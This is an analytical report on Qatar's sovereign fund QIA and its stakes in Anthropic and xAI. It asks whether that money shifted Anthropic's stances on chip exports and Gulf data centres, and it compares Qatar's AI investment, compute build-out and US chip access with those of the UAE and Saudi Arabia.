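If QIA's money had softened Anthropic's views, the company's positions on chips and data centres should have changed. Before the investment, Anthropic opposed both large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Amodei's reason was that authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. When WIRED asked about the memo, Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that the supply chain for developing frontier models should be on American soil, and that the company wanted to serve the Middle East commercially under its usage policy.

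Anthropic has kept up its campaign on China since QIA invested, but this is weak evidence about Qatari influence because Qatar has no obvious interest in changing the company's position. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei attacked the US decision to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China, and the policy paper of May 2026 also focused on China.

The Gulf is a better test, but the evidence there is thinner. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, also from January 2026, Amodei still counted large data centres in undemocratic countries as a danger, because their governments could seize them. He treated this as a smaller danger than China. This position is milder than the campaign for a ban that the memo describes, but by then the US government had approved huge Gulf projects, and there was less to gain from opposing them.

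In November 2026 the US agreed to let Qatar import advanced chips, a type of decision Anthropic might once have opposed. The company is not known to have commented. Its silence could be a sign of Qatar's soft power, but the agreement came three days after Anthropic completed its IPO, and the company may have given up on an argument it had lost. Public opposition would have been good evidence that QIA's investment had not made Anthropic hold back.

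No deal between Anthropic or xAI and a Qatari state body is publicly known either. An ordinary sale of Claude to a Qatari ministry would be weak evidence of influence, since Amodei described commercial business in the region in the memo as "pure positive" if Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy. An Anthropic data centre in Qatar, or an exception to that policy for a Qatari customer, would be much stronger evidence.

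### How QIA has behaved as an owner

EnterpriseAM calls Qatar "the quiet financial investor", and QIA's record at smaller AI companies mostly fits this. The chief executive of Cresta, a customer service company that QIA has backed, says the fund has interfered little. He had reasons to be polite about a shareholder that might invest again, but his account is consistent with the small stakes QIA now prefers.

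QIA was more involved at the start-up Builder.ai, where it had a seat on the board, but the seat did not protect its investment when the company failed. Bloomberg reported that the fund learned of the company's financial problems in late 2024. Al-Hardan declined to comment.

Neither company is a good comparison for Anthropic or xAI. Cresta automates call centres and Builder.ai promised to make apps with little or no coding, and the Qatari government had no evident political reason to interfere with either. Their experience suggests that QIA doesn't meddle in the ordinary running of a business, but it doesn't show what QIA would do if a company it partly owned opposed something Qatar badly wanted, such as more chips.

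## How does Qatar's approach differ from those of the UAE and Saudi Arabia?

Qatar has mostly bought small stakes in foreign AI companies and has only recently begun to build computing capacity at home. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) does both on a much larger scale. Saudi Arabia concentrates on data centres in the kingdom and wants the companies it funds to use them. The gap narrowed in 2026, when QIA bought more of Anthropic and the US agreed to let Qatar import far more chips than it yet seems able to house.

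| | Qatar | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main investors | QIA, a general-purpose state fund | MGX, a specialist AI investor | The Public Investment Fund (PIF) and its AI company, Humain; Kingdom Holding |
| Frontier AI stakes | Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceX) | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceX) | xAI (now SpaceX) |
| National AI company | Qai, 2025 | G42, 2018 | Humain, 2025 |
| Computing capacity at home | Small; Qai was installing its first chips in October 2026 | 5-gigawatt campus under construction, first 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026 | 467 megawatts of data centres of all kinds in early 2026 |
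| Own language models | Fanar, from a research institute | Yes, including G42's Jais | Yes, Humain's ALLaM |
| US chip access | Up to 300,000 through 2028, a third of them for Qai | No licence needed for the government and approved companies | Licences needed; up to 35,000 chips approved in 2025 |

### MGX, G42 and the Abu Dhabi campus

The AI conglomerate G42 and the wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in Abu Dhabi in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it. MGX has backed Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which gave the UAE more exposure to private AI companies than any other Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

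MGX has helped lead funding rounds at frontier AI companies, while QIA is known only to have joined them. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion Series G and a $122 billion round at OpenAI. MGX also joined Anthropic's Series H and xAI's $20 billion round, and bought more Anthropic shares in the flotation. The Intercept described MGX as a late arrival at Anthropic, but Varghese writes that it held a stake before Series G. If so, MGX acquired that stake without appearing on Anthropic's list of Series F investors.

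MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the close of their first day of trading, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. A holding is worth more than the gain on it, so MGX's shares were worth more than $20 billion, or over 1.1% of Anthropic at that price. QIA would have owned only about 0.8% after Series H even if it had invested $1 billion in each of its three rounds. MGX had not sold its shares, so its gain still rose and fell with the price. The shares fell by 8.5% the next day, which would have cut the gain by at least $1.7 billion.

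G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually supply 5 gigawatts of power to AI data centres, with partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, June 2026) reported that the first Nvidia chips had arrived in May and that the first 200 megawatts should start operating before the end of the year. No known report confirms that they are operating.

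MGX also invests in data centres abroad. It and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and committed a further $5 billion to expand it. MGX also plans up to 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity in France with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which would get priority access.

### Humain and Saudi Arabia's focus on building at home

Gulf sovereign wealth funds are using their capital to gain a competitive advantage at home, according to Deloitte. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's $900 billion PIF set up in May 2025, pursues that aim even when it buys shares in foreign companies. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says it will invest only in companies that commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to basing staff in the country. "We don't do passive investments," he said (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data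 center expansion*).

Saudi money reached xAI by at least two routes. Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, joined the late-2024 round in which QIA made its first direct investment. Humain then put $3 billion into the Series E, about 30 times what QIA typically spends on a deal. At the merger valuations, that stake would have converted into roughly 30 million SpaceX shares. PIF reported owning more than 154 million at the end of June 2026, so it must have acquired most of its holding in other ways.

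Humain and xAI had already announced plans in November 2025 for a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. This is the kind of bargain Amin describes, in which Humain supplies money and computing power and gains a large customer. No known report shows that construction has begun.

Several of Humain's other projects are further along, though they are small compared with its targets of 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. AMD chips are already running in Saudi Arabia for Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In September, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that the two companies had started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. The next month, Humain invited bids for a 100-megawatt site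 in Riyadh, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Together, the two 100-megawatt projects would supply about a tenth of the 2030 target.

Humain also has an American customer for 50 of the 84 megawatts in its latest expansion with Nvidia, though The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name the company.

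Finding the money has become harder. PIF wants the companies it owns to draw less on state funds, according to Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal. Humain therefore plans to list its shares by 2029 and is seeking outside investors for a $2.5 billion data centre fund. It still seeks state money too, and in November it signed $667 million of financing with the kingdom's infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

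### Qatar's smaller base

QIA is a general-purpose fund, so it has to weigh AI against other investments, from department stores to power companies. It is not known to require the companies it invests in to build or hire in Qatar. Qatar's specialist AI company, Qai, was founded seven months after Saudi Arabia's Humain and about seven years after the UAE's G42.

Qai also has a narrower role than G42 and Humain, which build their own large language models. It plans to evaluate and sell existing models instead, according to PYMNTS's *Qatar Launches National AI Firm as Gulf Tech Investments Ramp Up*. Qatar already has the Fanar models, which a research institute developed. The first version was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with Arabic making up 40% of the data. Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches national AI company under QIA* suggests that Qai could supply the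 organisation and capital to expand such projects. The UAE's Jais and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM also specialise in Arabic. None of these models matches Claude or Grok, so all three countries still depend on foreign developers for the best models.

The gap in computing capacity is wider. Qatar has far fewer data centres than either neighbour, according to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by iFynx, a software company with clients in all three countries. MEEZA's December lease covers 3.6 megawatts, less than 1% of Saudi Arabia's capacity at the start of the year. The largest known project involving Qai is in England.

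### American chips and Pax Silica

All three states need US permission to import the best AI chips. Until late 2025, the US blocked large sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In November 2025, the US let the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain buy up to 35,000 chips each. Qatar received no comparable approval at the time.

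The UAE then pulled ahead in July 2026, when the US Commerce Department moved it into a group of countries, mostly close allies, that face looser export controls. Saudi Arabia is not in the group. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies no longer needed licences for advanced chips. The approved companies include G42 and American firms operating in the UAE, such as OpenAI and xAI. The department also promised to "favorably review" applications for exports to MGX.

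The department justified the change partly by the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, and also mentioned more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The mention of investment supports the idea that a Gulf state's total investment can help its case for chips, but it is little evidence about the effect of any single stake. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the change, saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. She also pointed to reported concerns that sensitive technology could leak to China.

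Qatar's agreement of November 2026 allows up to 300,000 chips, compared with 35,000 under the approvals of 2025, but these totals overstate how much more generous it is. The Commerce Department reserved up to 200,000 of the chips for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, so Qatari-run sites can get at most 100,000. The total is also a ceiling for about two years, whereas the UAE's approved companies no longer need individual licences. As of early December, iFynx had found no confirmed sale under the agreement.

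Qatar would also need data centres to house the chips. A current Nvidia AI chip uses very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. At that rate, 300,000 chips would need about 600 megawatts, more than the total capacity of Saudi Arabia's data centres in early 2026. The agreement adds rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and US officials will monitor compliance.

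Qatar had moved closer to American technology policy before the chip agreement. In January 2026 it signed the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led commitment to secure technology supply chains. The UAE also takes part, and its delegation attended a summit in Washington in June, according to WAM's *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026) reported that at the November talks that accompanied the agreement, American officials welcomed Qatar's signature and discussed further QIA investment in the US.

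Signing Pax Silica may have helped Qatar get chips, but the agreement came ten months later. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026) lists the agreement's wider aims as access to technology, investment in both directions and closer ties between private companies.

### Why Qatar has moved more slowly

Sara Bazoobandi, the researcher who thinks QIA feared falling behind its neighbours, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds follow a "flying geese pattern", in which the rest tend to follow when one enters a new market, sector or region. Qatar's national AI company, Qai, fits this pattern. Semafor's *Qatar launches $20B AI push to compete with Saudi, UAE* (2025) presented it as Qatar's answer to Humain and G42. The Qatari state news agency called the November agreement an AI acceleration partnership, the name the UAE and the US had given theirs in 2025.

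The frontier AI stakes fit less well with the idea that Qatar follows its neighbours, because QIA was among the earlier Gulf investors in both Anthropic and xAI. It was the first Gulf fund that Anthropic named as an investor in a funding round, although a Mubadala company had earlier bought Anthropic shares from FTX. QIA also invested in xAI more than a year before Humain did.

Qatar's late start explains much of its gap with the UAE, whose G42 had existed for about seven years when Qai launched. The national companies' founding dates explain less of the gap with Saudi Arabia, since Humain is barely older than Qai. But Humain had more to build on, because Saudi data centre capacity had been growing quickly since 2021.

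Caution may be another reason. Bloomberg wrote in 2025 that Qatar had moved "relatively more gingerly" than its neighbours, and QIA's small deals and its loss on Builder.ai make that plausible. But QIA kept buying Anthropic shares as their price rose sharply, which a very cautious fund would probably not have done. It seems careful about how much it invests in any one company but fairly willing to join expensive rounds.

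It is harder to tell whether Qatar was simply less ambitious. Its roughly three million residents are too few to fill a giant AI campus, but the UAE is also small and builds largely for foreign customers. Qatar has plenty of gas to generate electricity, and the Middle East Institute (2026) argues that Gulf governments expect to gain lasting leverage by offering the world both energy and large-scale computing. Qatar could have pursued that plan earlier, and its request for hundreds of thousands of chips suggests that it wants to now. A late start is therefore a better explanation than permanently lower ambition.

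The contrast is weakening in other ways too. QIA joined three Anthropic rounds in a row, and MGX joined the last two of those. All three states invested in xAI's Series E, through QIA, MGX and Humain. QIA and MGX have also both backed Databricks.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are looking for outside partners for their AI companies, whereas Qai has had one, Brookfield, from the start. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside capital, and possibly American majority ownership, would help G42 and Humain keep their access to US technology.

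### Which approach is hardest to replace?

Money alone gives an investor little influence over Anthropic or SpaceX now that both can sell shares to the public. Computing power is scarcer, and the UAE has the strongest offer, with an Abu Dhabi campus planned for gigawatts of power and chips that approved companies can import without a licence. If OpenAI came to depend on that campus, it might need years to find equivalent capacity elsewhere.

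But the UAE's advantage depends on Washington. Hancock reports that G42's licence-free access lasts only until 2027 unless the company changes its structure. The campus is also less useful to Anthropic, which has said that the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil. MGX's share of Aligned could be more useful to Anthropic, because Aligned's data centres are mostly in the United States. MGX probably has a larger stake in Anthropic than QIA does, but other investors could replace its money too.

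Saudi Arabia attaches a condition to its money, which could give it more lasting ties, because a company that has moved staff and computing work into the kingdom can't leave as easily as it can replace a shareholder. Humain's unnamed US customer is a sign that some companies want Saudi capacity. But the condition may put off companies that can raise money elsewhere. Dario Amodei wanted to refuse requests for data centres in the region even when Anthropic still badly needed Gulf money. Humain also has to finance and build most of the capacity it is offering.

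QIA's money comes with no known conditions, which makes it easier for a wary company to accept but also easier to replace. Ping Wu, chief executive of Cresta, called the fund "patient, permanent capital" and told Bloomberg that its staff had introduced him to other Gulf investors. Such introductions help a young company, but Anthropic and SpaceX hardly need them. If QIA mainly wants a return, being replaceable matters little once it owns the shares, and it avoids the risk of building a huge campus that might lack customers or be caught in a regional war.

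Qatar could gain a stronger position through the American-run data centres that its chip agreement allows. The Commerce Department's announcement does not name the companies that would operate them. If Anthropic or SpaceX came to rely on one of these centres, Qatar would have a say over the centre's land and electricity, a form of influence that QIA's shares do not provide.
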